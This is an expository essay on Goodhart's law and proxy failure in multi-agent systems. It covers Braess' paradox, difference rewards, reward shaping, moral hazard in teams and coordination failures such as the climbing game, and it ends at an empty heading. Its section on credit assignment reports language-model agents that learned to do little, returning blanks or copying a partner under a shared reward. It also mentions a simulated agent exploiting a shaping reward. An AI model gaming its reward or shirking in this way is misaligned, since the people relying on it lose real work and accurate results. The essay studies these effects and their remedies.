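# Can shared long-term goals keep self-optimising agents from defeating the group's aim?

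## Goodhart's law with one agent and with many

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people use it as a target. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when they are used for control. The best-known wording, from the 1990s, is blunter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

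*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) opens with a case from Hanoi. In 1902 French colonial officials, afraid of plague, offered a bounty for dead rats. The piles of corpses became a nuisance, so the officials switched to paying for tails alone. Thousands of tails came in. Then people began to notice live rats without tails, and some residents turned out to be breeding rats for the bounty. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged.

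The officials wanted fewer rats but paid for tails, so tails were their proxy. John and colleagues propose the name proxy failure for such cases, in which optimising a proxy weakens its link to the goal it stood for. Often the link weakens only partly and the proxy remains of some use, but in worse cases, optimising it stops helping the goal or starts harming it. John and colleagues also point out that this can happen without anyone cheating, because rewarding or selecting on an imperfect measure is enough to create optimisation pressure, meaning how hard and how widely agents search for actions that raise the measure. How far the proxy diverges from the goal depends on this pressure.

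Many systems have no single optimiser. Drivers, laboratories and network routers each optimise their own measure, a local proxy, while the group is meant to achieve something else, the group aim. Would sharing a long-term objective help the agents achieve the group aim? Would trust help, meaning that each agent expects the others to serve the group aim even when a local proxy rewards them for not doing so?

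Giving all the agents the same goal leaves much of the problem unsolved. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use the category "miscoordination" for agents that fail to cooperate although they have the same goal. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, warns that closely related goals can make over-optimisation worse, even when the goals are aligned. "The same goal" can also mean several quite different arrangements.

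### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy caused by optimisation. It distinguishes four variants by what causes the collapse. Basketball provides examples of most of them.

The regressional variant of Goodhart's law affects a coach who drafts players on height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with ability, so choosing the tallest candidates also selects for whatever makes the two differ. In the simplest model, the proxy M is the goal G plus random noise. The candidate with the highest M probably has a high G, but probably also has positive noise, so G will tend to be lower than M. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure. In this simple model the effect is fairly benign, because the coach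 still gets a better team than one drawn at random, though not as good as one would expect from the players' heights.

In the extremal variant, selection leads to cases unlike any in which people observed the original correlation. Manheim's forum post *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* gives the example of Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, who stood 2.72 metres because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. This failure occurs either because the rule was always too simple and its error becomes large only in extreme cases, or because the world works differently past some boundary. An example of the second is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design limits.

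Someone who takes up basketball to get taller, because basketball players are tall, makes the causal mistake. The correlation is real, but playing basketball doesn't make people taller. A teacher who raises grades by rewriting them makes the same mistake, because changing the grades doesn't change how much the students have learned.

The adversarial variant needs another party with its own goals, such as Hanoi's rat breeders. They wanted the bounty, saw how the officials paid it out, and produced tails in a way the officials hadn't thought of.

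Demski and Garrabrant (2019) say in *Embedded Agency* that the variants of Goodhart's law tend to appear one after another as optimisation gets stronger, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. A measure that works well under weak optimisation may therefore still fail under stronger optimisation.

Strong pressure on a measure can waste effort or do damage, depending on how big the rare, extreme errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works this out for a simple statistical setting. If the gap between measure and goal follows a normal distribution, Goodhart's law holds only in a very weak form. If the gap follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, higher scores go with worse results among the highest scorers. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a corresponding pattern in software agents that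 learn from reward, where pursuing the proxy helps up to some threshold and then hurts.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can find that threshold beforehand for general-purpose AI, because doing so would require knowing about exactly those rare errors that nobody has observed yet. That seems right for systems meant to satisfy complicated human preferences. In a small model with known costs, though, we can observe the threshold being crossed.

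### Six travellers and a new road

Several optimisers in one system cause problems that a single optimiser doesn't. One agent's actions have side effects on the others that its own measure leaves out. Together, agents can also push a system past a point that none of them could reach alone, which Manheim calls group overoptimisation. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, observes that when a proxy decides a competition, the competitors target it, including those who would rather serve the goal behind it.

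Side effects alone can defeat a group's aim. A clear example is Braess' paradox, published by Dietrich Braess in 1968, in which adding a road to a network makes every journey slower. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) gives a version small enough to check by hand.

Six travellers go from one town to another, and there are two routes. Each route has a bottleneck, which takes 10x minutes when x travellers use it, and a long road, which takes 50 + x minutes. The north route starts with the long road, and the south route starts with the bottleneck. If three travellers take each route, everyone spends 30 minutes in a bottleneck and 53 on a long road. That makes 83 minutes each and 498 in total.

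The group aim here is to minimise total travel time, and each traveller's own travel time is the local proxy. On these old roads the proxy is a very good one. Suppose four travellers go north and two go south. The northern trips take 94 minutes each and the southern ones 72. If one of the four switches to the southern route, that traveller's trip drops to 83 minutes and the total drops from 520 to 498. The same pattern holds for other splits. With a travellers on one route and b on the other, the total is 300 + 11(a² + b²). A switch lowers this total exactly when it makes the split more even, which is also exactly when it shortens the switching traveller's own trip. Travellers who switch only to save themselves time therefore end up at the even split, which has the lowest total.

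Now someone builds a connecting road, with a travel time of 10 + x minutes, from the end of the southern bottleneck to the start of the northern one. This creates a shortcut through both bottlenecks that avoids both long roads. For a single traveller on empty roads, it cuts the journey from 61 minutes to 31.

With six travellers, the result is different. If they start split three-three and one southern traveller tries the shortcut, that traveller's trip takes 30 minutes at the first bottleneck, 11 on the connecting road and 40 at the second bottleneck, which four travellers now use. The total is 81 minutes, two fewer than before. Tao, Baxter and Weaver (2025), in *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing*, make the same comparison from the junction, where going straight on takes 53 minutes and going by the new road takes 11 + 40 = 51.

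This lengthens the trip for each of the three northern travellers to 93 minutes. One of them works out that the trip would take 40 + 12 + 40 = 92 minutes using the shortcut, and switches to it too.

| Travellers north / south / shortcut | North pays | South pays | Shortcut pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 3 / 0 | 83 | 83 | no users | 498 |
| 3 / 2 / 1 | 93 | 82 | 81 | 524 |
| 2 / 2 / 2 | 92 | 92 | 92 | 552 |

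The switching stops here, because any further change would make the traveller who made it slower. Leaving the shortcut would now mean a trip of 93 minutes, and entering it, or swapping one old route for the other, would mean 103. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing only its own choice. Every traveller is nine minutes worse off than before the road opened. The old roads are still there, and the travellers could still split three and three, but no one can restore that split alone. A traveller who gives up the shortcut loses one minute and saves the other five 29 minutes between them, but that traveller's own travel time reflects only the one-minute loss.

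The proxy failed because the range of available actions changed. It worked perfectly while there were two routes, and failed when agents searching in the same selfish way could find a third. So optimisation pressure can rise because agents have more options, even if none of them searches any harder. Nobody measured anything badly, and the six local proxies add up exactly to the group aim. Nor was anyone trying to exploit a measure, so even the adversarial variant, probably the closest of the four, is an awkward fit.

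*Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) compares Braess' paradox to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game. Both are social dilemmas: each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all end up worse off if everyone does. They differ in that the selfish move in the Prisoner's Dilemma is better for a player whatever the other does, whereas here a third user of the shortcut would do worse by taking it than by staying off it. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) cites real-world observations of Braess' paradox in New York, Boston and Seoul.

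### Why agents have local proxies at all

Each traveller could time their own journey but could not see the times of the other five, who were in other cars. The travellers therefore could not simply have minimised the group's total travel time.

Tao and colleagues faced this problem with routers, the machines that pass data packets through a network. A router has information only about the packets that pass through it. To let every router learn from the whole network's performance, Tao and colleagues had to send each one the trip times of all arriving packets. They concede that doing so instantly is unrealistic, but they found that a more realistic, delayed broadcast made little difference to their results. This obstacle can therefore be easy to remove in a small network.

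Assigning credit is harder. Suppose the travellers do hear the total each evening, and one day it goes from 498 to 524. They can't tell from the total whose choice was responsible. Six travellers might work it out, but when six thousand all vary their routes a little from day to day, the effect of any one choice can't be separated from the effects of the others. Hammond and colleagues list this problem, credit assignment, among the ways agents with a common goal fail to coordinate.

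Braganza also explains that people have to produce a proxy soon enough to use it and with the resources at hand. Journal editors would like to know whether a finding will replicate before they accept the paper, but that information doesn't exist yet, so a hiring committee that relies on publication records can't use it either. Tests have a limited number of questions, and papers have a limited number of reviewers. Anyone who must choose between candidates also needs to rank them on a single scale, however crude. Braganza therefore thinks that societies often can't do away with proxies, and that this is why the dangers deserve attention.

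An objective that covers the whole group but only the present moment is still a proxy for the group's long-run objective. Wolpert and Tumer consider routers that choose, at each moment, whatever minimises the cost of *all* the traffic then under way. These choices account for every side effect on other current traffic, but they can still give worse results on average over time because they change the conditions that later traffic meets.

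### What sharing a long-term objective can mean

Agents can share a long-term objective under at least four arrangements. Each works through a different mechanism, so it matters which one someone proposes.

A designer may *reward* agents on the group aim, replacing each agent's local proxy with a reward computed from the group's result. This changes which actions are rewarded. The designer can give every agent the group's total, or use a more selective reward, such as a difference reward, which credits each agent only with what its own contribution changes. Tao and colleagues used the total to reward routers on the same six-traveller network with the new road in place, and the routers learned the three-three split. This requires a designer who controls the rewards and can compute the group aim, or something close to it.

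Agents may instead *care* about the group aim while a local proxy still decides how they fare. Braganza's scientists, for example, want to produce knowledge but also need publications to keep their jobs. The outcome depends on how much weight agents give the aim relative to the proxy. On the road network, very little is enough. If each driver counted a minute of other people's time as a tenth of a minute of their own, the three-three split would hold, because the first driver to take the shortcut would save two minutes but add 28 minutes in total to the other five drivers' journeys. But the proxy matters more to a scientist, who may lose their livelihood over a thin publication record, than to a driver, who only risks arriving two minutes after a rival.

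A third possibility is that the agents have a long common future but no common goal. The drivers care only about their own travel time, but they meet on the same roads every morning, and one who expects the others to respond tomorrow may have reason to avoid the shortcut today. Mutual trust matters here because each driver's choice depends on what they expect the others to do.

Finally, agents may share a *measure* that is itself a proxy. Their objective is then fully shared, but it differs from the group aim. Suppose the road authority has traffic counters only on the two long roads, and asks all six drivers to minimise the total time spent there. The drivers agree, trust one another and cooperate fully. All six take the shortcut. The measured total falls to zero, but each driver spends 136 minutes on the trip, so the real total rises to 816 minutes.

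## Deriving each agent's reward from the group's aim

The road authority's counters covered only two of the roads, so even willing drivers minimised the wrong thing. Suppose instead that a designer can measure the whole group aim and choose what to reward each agent for. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, ask which private rewards will lead agents that learn by trial and error to serve the group. They compare the task with antitrust law, which adjusts the incentives of firms that already want profits. A designer of software agents has more freedom, because the designer chooses the whole reward and doesn't have to work with existing wants.

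### Factored rewards

Agents can defeat the group's aim even when their private rewards add up to it. The six travellers' own travel times add up to the group aim, yet they still lead to the 552-minute outcome. The result depends on how an agent's reward changes when that agent alone changes its action.

Write z for the list of everyone's actions, G(z) for how well the group does, and gᵢ(z) for the reward of agent i. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call a system factored if, for every agent i and every pair z and z′ that differ only in what agent i does,

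gᵢ(z) ≥ gᵢ(z′) if and only if G(z) ≥ G(z′).

An agent with a factored reward gains from changing its action exactly when the change raises the group's objective, G. The two gains can differ in size, and the change may lower another agent's reward.

Each traveller's own time was a factored reward on the old roads but stopped being one when the connecting road was added. A designer who had checked a local reward on the old roads would therefore need to check it again on the new ones.

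In a tragedy of the commons, each agent does the best it can for itself and the group suffers as a result. Factored rewards rule this out at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can raise its own reward by changing only its own action. Because the rewards are factored, no agent can raise G that way either. In the pattern with two drivers on each route, a driver who gave up the shortcut would cut the total by 28 minutes. A factored reward would make that switch worthwhile, so the pattern would not be an equilibrium. The list of actions with the highest possible G is always an equilibrium under factored rewards, because no change can raise G further.

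The guarantee covers changes by one agent at a time. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, point out that an equilibrium of this kind is a maximum only along each agent's own axis, so a group can still be stuck where improvement would require two agents to move together. The guarantee also doesn't help if G leaves out part of the group's aim.

### What a large group does to the signal

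The simplest factored reward is the team reward, gᵢ = G. Every agent receives the group's full result, so it can't gain unless the group does. Under team reward, a southern driver who left the three-three split for the new road would lose 26 instead of gaining 2, because the total would rise from 498 to 524.

The driver has to find this out by trying, though, and the other drivers are trying things too. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer measure the difficulty with a ratio they call learnability:

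λᵢ = ‖∇ᵢ gᵢ‖ / ‖∇₋ᵢ gᵢ‖

The numerator measures how steeply agent i's reward changes with its own action, and the denominator measures how steeply that reward changes with the actions of all the other agents. When the ratio is high, an agent's reward depends mostly on its own action.

Under team reward, learnability shrinks as the group grows. In the easiest case, G is the sum of N separate contributions, one from each agent. The numerator of the ratio is 1 and the denominator is √(N − 1), so learnability is 0.1 for 101 agents and 0.01 for 10,001. If the others vary their contributions independently, the number of trials an agent needs to see the effect of its own choice grows roughly in proportion to N.

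The same thing happens on the roads. Suppose there are a hundred towns, each with six drivers and its own copy of the network, and every driver is rewarded for keeping the national total low. That total is 49,800 minutes when the drivers in every town split three and three. One driver tries the shortcut and adds 26 minutes. If a driver in each of twenty other towns tries it on the same morning, they add another 520. The first driver's reward drops by 546, but only 26 of that comes from the first driver's choice.

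### Difference rewards

A difference reward removes much of this noise. It credits an agent with the group's result minus the result without that agent:

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z with agent i removed)

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer call it the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never lived. In their general version, the designer sets the agent's action to some fixed value, and setting it to zero is equivalent to removing the agent.

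Difference rewards are factored because the subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so a change in agent i's action alters Dᵢ and G by the same amount. Removing agent i is only one way to get such a term. Tumer and Wolpert show that a designer can subtract any quantity that depends only on the other agents' actions, and can then rescale the result.

The difference reward for the tempted southern driver compares the group's total travel time with and without that driver. Without the driver, the other five, three going north and two south, take 393 minutes in total. If the driver takes the southern route, the total is 498 minutes, so the driver adds 105 minutes, made up of an 83-minute trip and 22 minutes of delay to others. If the driver takes the new road, the total is 524 minutes, so the driver adds 131 minutes, made up of an 81-minute trip and 50 minutes of delay to others.

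| Reward (in minutes, as a negative number) | Stay on the southern route | Take the new road | Better for the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own travel time | −83 | −81 | Take the new road |
| Team reward | −498 | −524 | Stay |
| Difference reward | −105 | −131 | Stay |

A toll equal to the delay a driver causes would have the same effect, and Wolpert and Tumer treat tolls as a special case of giving agents new goals.

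In the example with a hundred towns, the other 99 contribute equally to both terms of the difference reward, so they cancel. Effects within the driver's own town cancel only partly. If the southern driver keeps the same route while a northern driver tries the shortcut, the southern driver's team reward falls by 26 and the difference reward still falls by 20. Difference rewards are most useful in large groups where most agents hardly affect one another.

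The world without the agent is hypothetical, and the designer doesn't have to simulate it realistically. They can delete the sixth driver from the record and add up the travel times again, without working out how the other five would have rerouted if the sixth had stayed at home. If the driver's choice today changes how others behave tomorrow, the designer has to delete those consequences too, or the subtracted term will still depend on the agent's action. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer use the term "effect set" for everything an action influences. Designers can usually only estimate this set, so the reward is approximately factored.

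### A bar with too many customers

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer tested these rewards on a version of the El Farol bar problem, the economist Brian Arthur's puzzle about a bar that is only enjoyable when it isn't crowded. Each week, 168 learning agents each choose one of seven nights. A night with y visitors is worth y·e^(−y/6) to the group, which is highest at six visitors. There are four times as many agents as the seven nights can comfortably hold, so the group does best when six agents go on each of six nights and the other 132 all go on the remaining night, making that night worth almost nothing.

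If each night's value is shared equally among that night's visitors, the shares add up to the group's total, but an agent can still gain from a move that lowers that total. An agent in the crowd of 132 gets next to nothing and would get 0.31 by moving to one of the good nights, which would lower that night's value from 2.21 to 2.18. With this reward the agents spread themselves evenly over the week, and in a typical run the group's result in week 2,000 was 3.25. The result was 6.01 with team reward and 13.05, nearly the optimum, with the difference reward.

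Team reward eventually reached the same level, but it took 6,500 weeks, more than thirty times as long as the difference reward. In an easier version where only one night counted, team reward took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as the difference reward. The difference reward also needs less information here, because an agent needs only the attendance on its own night, while team reward requires the figures for all seven.

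The 132 agents on the ruined night do terribly by any measure of their own enjoyment. G measures only the sum, and factored rewards promote whatever G measures, so a designer who also cared about fairness would have to include it in G.

### Routing experiments

The road example with six travellers comes from a paper by Wolpert and Tumer that is mainly about data traffic. They simulated four networks of five to eighteen routers, each with and without extra links, and compared two ways of choosing routes. In shortest-path routing, every router sends its packets along whichever path is best for those packets. The simulation gave these routers perfect information about current loads everywhere, which no real router has. The other routers learned from a difference reward. For each possible choice, such a router found the most similar situation in its past, and it then picked the choice that had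 earned the highest reward in those past situations.

One of the networks has the same cost formulas as the six travellers' roads. These are its average costs per packet:

| Load | Shortest path, old links | Shortest path, with new link | Learners, old links | Learners, with new link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.50 | 31.00 | 55.56 | 31.00 |
| 2 | 61.00 | 52.00 | 61.10 | 51.69 |
| 3 | 66.50 | 73.00 | 66.65 | 64.45 |
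| 4 | 72.00 | 87.37 | 72.25 | 73.41 |

In light traffic, the new link helps everyone. In heavier traffic, Braess' paradox appears under shortest-path routing, while the learners mostly avoid it. The learners do slightly worse on the old links because they have to estimate routing costs that the shortest-path routers are given.

New links raised the average cost in 18 of the 26 combinations of network, cost formula and traffic under shortest-path routing, and in 5 under the learners. The largest rise was 31% for shortest-path routing and 7% for the learners. Wolpert and Tumer state that the average cost under shortest-path routing was at most 32% higher than under the learners, but their results for the smallest network in the lightest traffic, 8.35 against 5.93, give a difference of 41%.

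The learners had help in achieving these figures. Their learning method was very crude, so Wolpert and Tumer had a version with full knowledge of all the loads make some of the decisions. They set the parameter that governs how often this happened to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without this help, the learners only matched shortest-path routing on the six travellers' network and did worse than it on the largest one. The experiments therefore give good evidence that the difference reward gives routers the right incentives, but much weaker evidence that simple learners can use it to learn good routes.

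Another weakness of the reward was that it counted only the costs of the current wave of traffic, so Wolpert and Tumer's routers ignored how their choices affected later waves. To prove that this can raise the long-run average cost, Wolpert and Tumer use a single router that sends one packet at a time down link A or link B. Each link's cost depends on its share of the last 1,000 packets. If A's share is x, a packet costs x² on A and 1 − x on B.

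A router that always picks the link with the lower current cost will settle where the two costs are equal, at x = 0.618. Its average cost is then at least 0.380. Sending only about 55% of packets down A lowers the average to 0.371 or less, because each packet on A also raises A's cost for the next 1,000 packets. The loss is only a few per cent, but neither better information nor more cooperation among present users would recover it. The designer therefore has to derive the rewards from a G that adds up results over the whole period that matters.

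### Short-term hints that leave the goal alone

When an agent learns to pursue a long-run objective, the reward may come only at the very end. A robot rewarded only for delivering a parcel may wander about for a long time before it receives anything. Designers therefore add rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. These added rewards are local proxies, and like any proxy they can go wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), describes a simulated bicycle whose rider learned to go round in circles, collecting a badly designed added reward again and again.

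Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that a hint must have to be safe for a single agent. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state looks. Moving from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor that the agent already applies to later rewards. Let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, and take γ = 1. Each metre towards the goal then earns 1 and each metre away costs 1, so a full circle earns nothing.

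Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the argument to many agents. When an agent's discounted extra rewards are summed over a whole run, the potential of each state along the way is added on arrival and subtracted on departure at the same discount, so the two cancel. Only the starting state's potential remains, so the agent's total return changes by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. If no agent could gain by changing its behaviour before, none can gain now, so the Nash equilibria are the same as without the extra rewards.

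Difference rewards work for much the same reason, since in both cases the designer adds or subtracts something that the agent's own behaviour can't affect. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that the form is also necessary, in the sense that any other kind of hint based on states may change the equilibria for some environment and set of rewards.

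Potential-based hints can still change which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small game for two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe state, which gives a reward of 9, and a state in which both agents have to pick the same action. If they match, they get 10, and if they don't, they lose 10. Without hints, the agents settled on matching in 72% of runs. With potentials that favoured matching, they did so in 100%. With potentials that favoured mismatching, they did so in 0% and chose the safe state instead, which is also an equilibrium of the original game. Devlin and Kudenko then tried hints without the potential form, including a flat bonus of 30 for reaching the mismatched state, and these agents did learn to mismatch. The bonus changed the game itself because it outweighed the loss of 10.

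So a short-term local reward of the right form needn't conflict with a long-term shared objective. But shaping preserves bad equilibria as well as good ones. If each driver's basic reward were their own travel time, the 552-minute pattern would still be an equilibrium, whatever potentials the designer added. Shaping can only speed up learning towards an equilibrium that the basic reward already supports.

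### Splitting the total

When the reward is a number in a computer, a designer can give every agent the group's full result. Money has to be divided, so ten people who together produce output worth 10 can't each take home 10. Economists call this constraint budget balance. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, writes it as s₁(x) + … + sₙ(x) = x, which means that the members' shares must add up to the output x, whatever its value.

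Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) studies the free riding that results. Suppose each of ten people chooses an effort e, which adds e to the output and imposes a burden worth e²/2 on that person. For the group, each person's effort is worth e − e²/2, which is greatest at e = 1. But if the output is shared equally, each person receives only a tenth of what their effort adds, so they choose e = 0.1, which maximises e/10 − e²/2. Output falls from 10 to 1, and after subtracting the burden of effort, the group is left with 0.95 instead of 5.

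Splitting the total equally among ten people does harm because each person weighs a tenth of the benefit against all of their own effort. If effort didn't matter to them, a tenth of the total would rank each person's actions in the same order as the full total does, and the reward would be factored. An equal split is therefore harmless for software agents that have no effort of their own to weigh, but damaging for people, who do.

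Holmstrom's solution is to give up budget balance, which creates a role for someone outside the team. An owner could, for instance, pay everyone a tenth of the output if it reaches 10 and nothing if it falls short. Someone who works at e = 1 then nets 0.5, while anyone who works less loses all their pay. The owner has to keep the withheld money, because the penalty would deter little if the team could share the money out afterwards. Holmstrom sees this as one reason firms with some separation between owners and workers have an advantage over partnerships.

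The scheme is harsh, though, and its success depends on how team members feel about risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, finds that contracts that break the budget produce the ideal effort when members are indifferent to risk, but not in general when they dislike it. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, find that small teams can have more efficient contracts than large ones when the employer sees only the joint output. Learning agents that share a team reward face a similar difficulty, because the joint result carries less information about each member as the team grows.

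### Learning who deserves the credit

Computing a difference reward requires working out what G would be with one agent missing. This is easy for six drivers with known travel times. For a team of robots that only finds out whether the job got done, nobody has a formula for G, so researchers have tried training a learning system to estimate each agent's share of the credit.

Two well-known methods date from 2018. Value decomposition learns to write the team's expected result as a sum of scores, one for each agent, and each agent tries to raise its own score. A counterfactual baseline takes the expected result of an agent's action and subtracts the average over the actions the agent might have taken, with the other agents' actions held fixed. Tumer and Wolpert had already proposed the same kind of subtraction for cases where G is known. They tested it on picking, from a collection of faulty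 measuring devices, a subset whose errors cancel out. With 100 devices and one agent per device, agents on team reward struggled to learn, while agents with the average subtracted did best. With 1,000 devices, agents with the average subtracted beat a simple search by a factor of up to twenty. The plain difference reward did less well there, and larger collections helped it no more than they helped random picking.

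Researchers developed such methods partly to address the problem of lazy agents. When one agent in a team has learned to do the job, a clumsy attempt by another lowers everyone's reward, so the second agent may learn to do as little as possible.

The same can happen in teams of language models. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied ReMA, a system in which one agent plans and monitors the work on a maths problem and another carries out the reasoning. Both get the same reward, which depends only on the final answer. To measure how much each agent contributed, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's access to one step at a time and recorded how far its prediction of the next step shifted. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. After training, the reasoning agent had far less than the planner, and it often returned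 blanks or copied what the planner had written. The team's score on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, went from 75.0 to 74.4, a difference of about three problems. That is too small to show that training did harm, but training on a shared reward did not improve the score either.

The common reward may not be the main cause of the laziness. ReMA's training method divides the learning signal from each attempt by its number of turns. If one successful attempt takes two turns and another takes six, each turn in the shorter attempt gets three times the weight. Attempts with a lazy agent tend to be short, so training favours them. This works rather like a private cost of effort in Holmstrom's model, which sets even an agent that receives the full team reward against the group's aim. But Zhang and colleagues report that removing the division only eased the problem, so something else must contribute.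 Weak credit for individual turns is a plausible candidate.

The remedy adds a reward for influence, averaged over similar steps in different attempts, and another that encourages the reasoning agent to discard misleading earlier work and start again. The best configuration scored 78.4. But rewarding influence is risky because it measures how much a step changes what comes next, and a misleading step can change it as much as a helpful one. Only the final-answer reward distinguishes between them. In the terms used for the drivers, influence is another local proxy and is not guaranteed to be factored.

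*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) is closer to the difference reward. It studies a pair of language models, one that proposes the reasoning and one that gives the final answer. A shared final reward sends both the same signal even when one contributes little or makes the result worse, so the method replaces it with counterfactual credit for each role.

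Other recent work tries to keep the mathematical guarantees while automating the hints. *ARMS* (2026), a method for teams whose rewards are rare, relies on a proof that if an agent's new reward ranks outcomes in the same order as the old one, its best responses stay the same, and so do the Nash equilibria. The proof covers only deterministic environments. When outcomes depend on chance, agents have to compare average rewards, so the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order.

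*MARS-RA* (2026), designed for teams of embodied agents, compares and ranks the agents' contributions, turns the rankings into scores, and uses the scores as potentials for reward shaping. The early proofs about shaping assumed fixed potentials, but these scores change during training. *MARS-RA* therefore relies on *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012), which showed that changing potentials also preserve the equilibria. This is a sensible way to use credit scores that nobody fully trusts, because a wrong score can't create a new equilibrium. It can still push the agents towards a worse equilibrium that already existed, as the bad hint did in the matching game.

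## Why agents with the same goal can still end up with a bad result

A bad hint can steer a team towards a poor equilibrium, but teams also get stuck in one without any hints. Suppose the shared objective matches the group's aim exactly and every agent receives the objective's full value as its reward. Suppose too that the group is small enough for each agent to notice the effect of its own actions, so credit assignment isn't the obstacle. The best combination of actions is then an equilibrium, but worse combinations can be equilibria too, and each agent has to choose without knowing what the others will do.

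A mild example is the road network before the connecting road was built. Say all six drivers want the lowest total travel time and know that an even split achieves it. There are twenty ways to split six drivers three and three, and all of them meet the goal equally well. If each driver chooses a route by tossing a coin, they split evenly only 31% of the time, and total travel time averages 531 minutes instead of 498.

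Agents that share one payoff and have full information can still get a bad result if they choose independently. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) warns that when several joint actions are equally good, each agent may pick its part of a different one, and the resulting combination may be bad, in some games arbitrarily so. This limits how far such a team can be treated as a single decision-maker, as theorists often do.

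Agents can learn to solve the mild version of this problem through practice. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, paired up learning agents in a game where both got 10 for picking the same one of two actions and nothing otherwise. Chance differences in early experience pushed each pair towards one of the actions. The pairs coordinated quickly, settling on each action in about half of the trials.

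### The climbing game

Mistakes reduce the payoff much more in Claus and Boutilier's climbing game. Agents A and B each pick action 0, 1 or 2, and both receive the amount shown in the table. The last row and column give each action's average payoff against a partner who picks at random.

| | A picks 0 | A picks 1 | A picks 2 | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B picks 0 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
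| B picks 1 | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| B picks 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |
| A's average | −6.3 | −7.7 | 3.7 | |

The agents get the highest reward, 11, when both choose action 0. But before they have learned anything, they choose more or less at random. With a partner who does this, A's average reward is (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or −6.3, for action 0 and (0 + 6 + 5)/3, or 3.7, for action 2. Action 2 also has the best average for B. Both agents therefore drop action 0 and settle on action 2, which gives a reward of 5.

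While A keeps picking action 2, B does better by switching to action 1, which gives both agents 6. A then does better by switching to action 1 too, which gives them 7. They stay there because if either agent tries action 0 alone, both get −30. Claus and Boutilier's learners followed this path.

Researchers call this problem relative overgeneralisation. According to *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), it occurs when agents converge on a worse equilibrium because its actions earn a higher average reward when the partner acts arbitrarily. The agents judge each action by that average, although the value of the best action depends on the partner choosing the action that matches it.

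The two agents have identical payoffs, so neither has reason to doubt the other's motives, but A still needs to know which action B will pick. If B picks only 0 or 1, action 0 is A's best choice only when B picks 0 more than 77% of the time. A can therefore be right to avoid action 0, which could give both agents the highest payoff, even when it knows that B shares its goal completely.

Difference rewards don't help here. They subtract from A's reward an amount that depends only on B's action. Averaged over B's choices, that amount is the same for all three of A's actions, so action 2 still looks best.

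Observing a partner's actions helps surprisingly little. Claus and Boutilier compared agents that track only the average reward of their own actions with agents that watch their partner and learn the value of every pair of actions. The second kind can learn that choosing action 0 together gives a reward of 11, but they still weigh each action by how often they expect the partner to match it. Under suitable conditions, which include exploring less over time, both kinds almost surely end up at an equilibrium. It need not be the best one, and the agents become less likely to try action 0 together as they explore less.

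The centralised critic, a more modern design, has the same weakness. It sees all the agents' actions during training and scores them. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that in the climbing game, one common type of centralised critic pushes the agents in the same direction, on average, as separate critics would. The critic can learn that it is best for both agents to choose action 0, but each agent still adjusts its behaviour according to an average over its partner's actions.

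Larger groups can make the problem worse even when no agent is penalised. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a version for n agents in which the team earns n if all choose the best action, nothing if only some do, and n/2 if none do. If the other agents pick at random from three actions, then with two agents the best action has the same average reward as either of the two safe actions. With six agents, a safe action's average is 16 times as high as the best action's, and with ten it is 256 times as high, because the chance that all the others pick the best action shrinks faster than the chance that none of them do.

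### How well the remedies work

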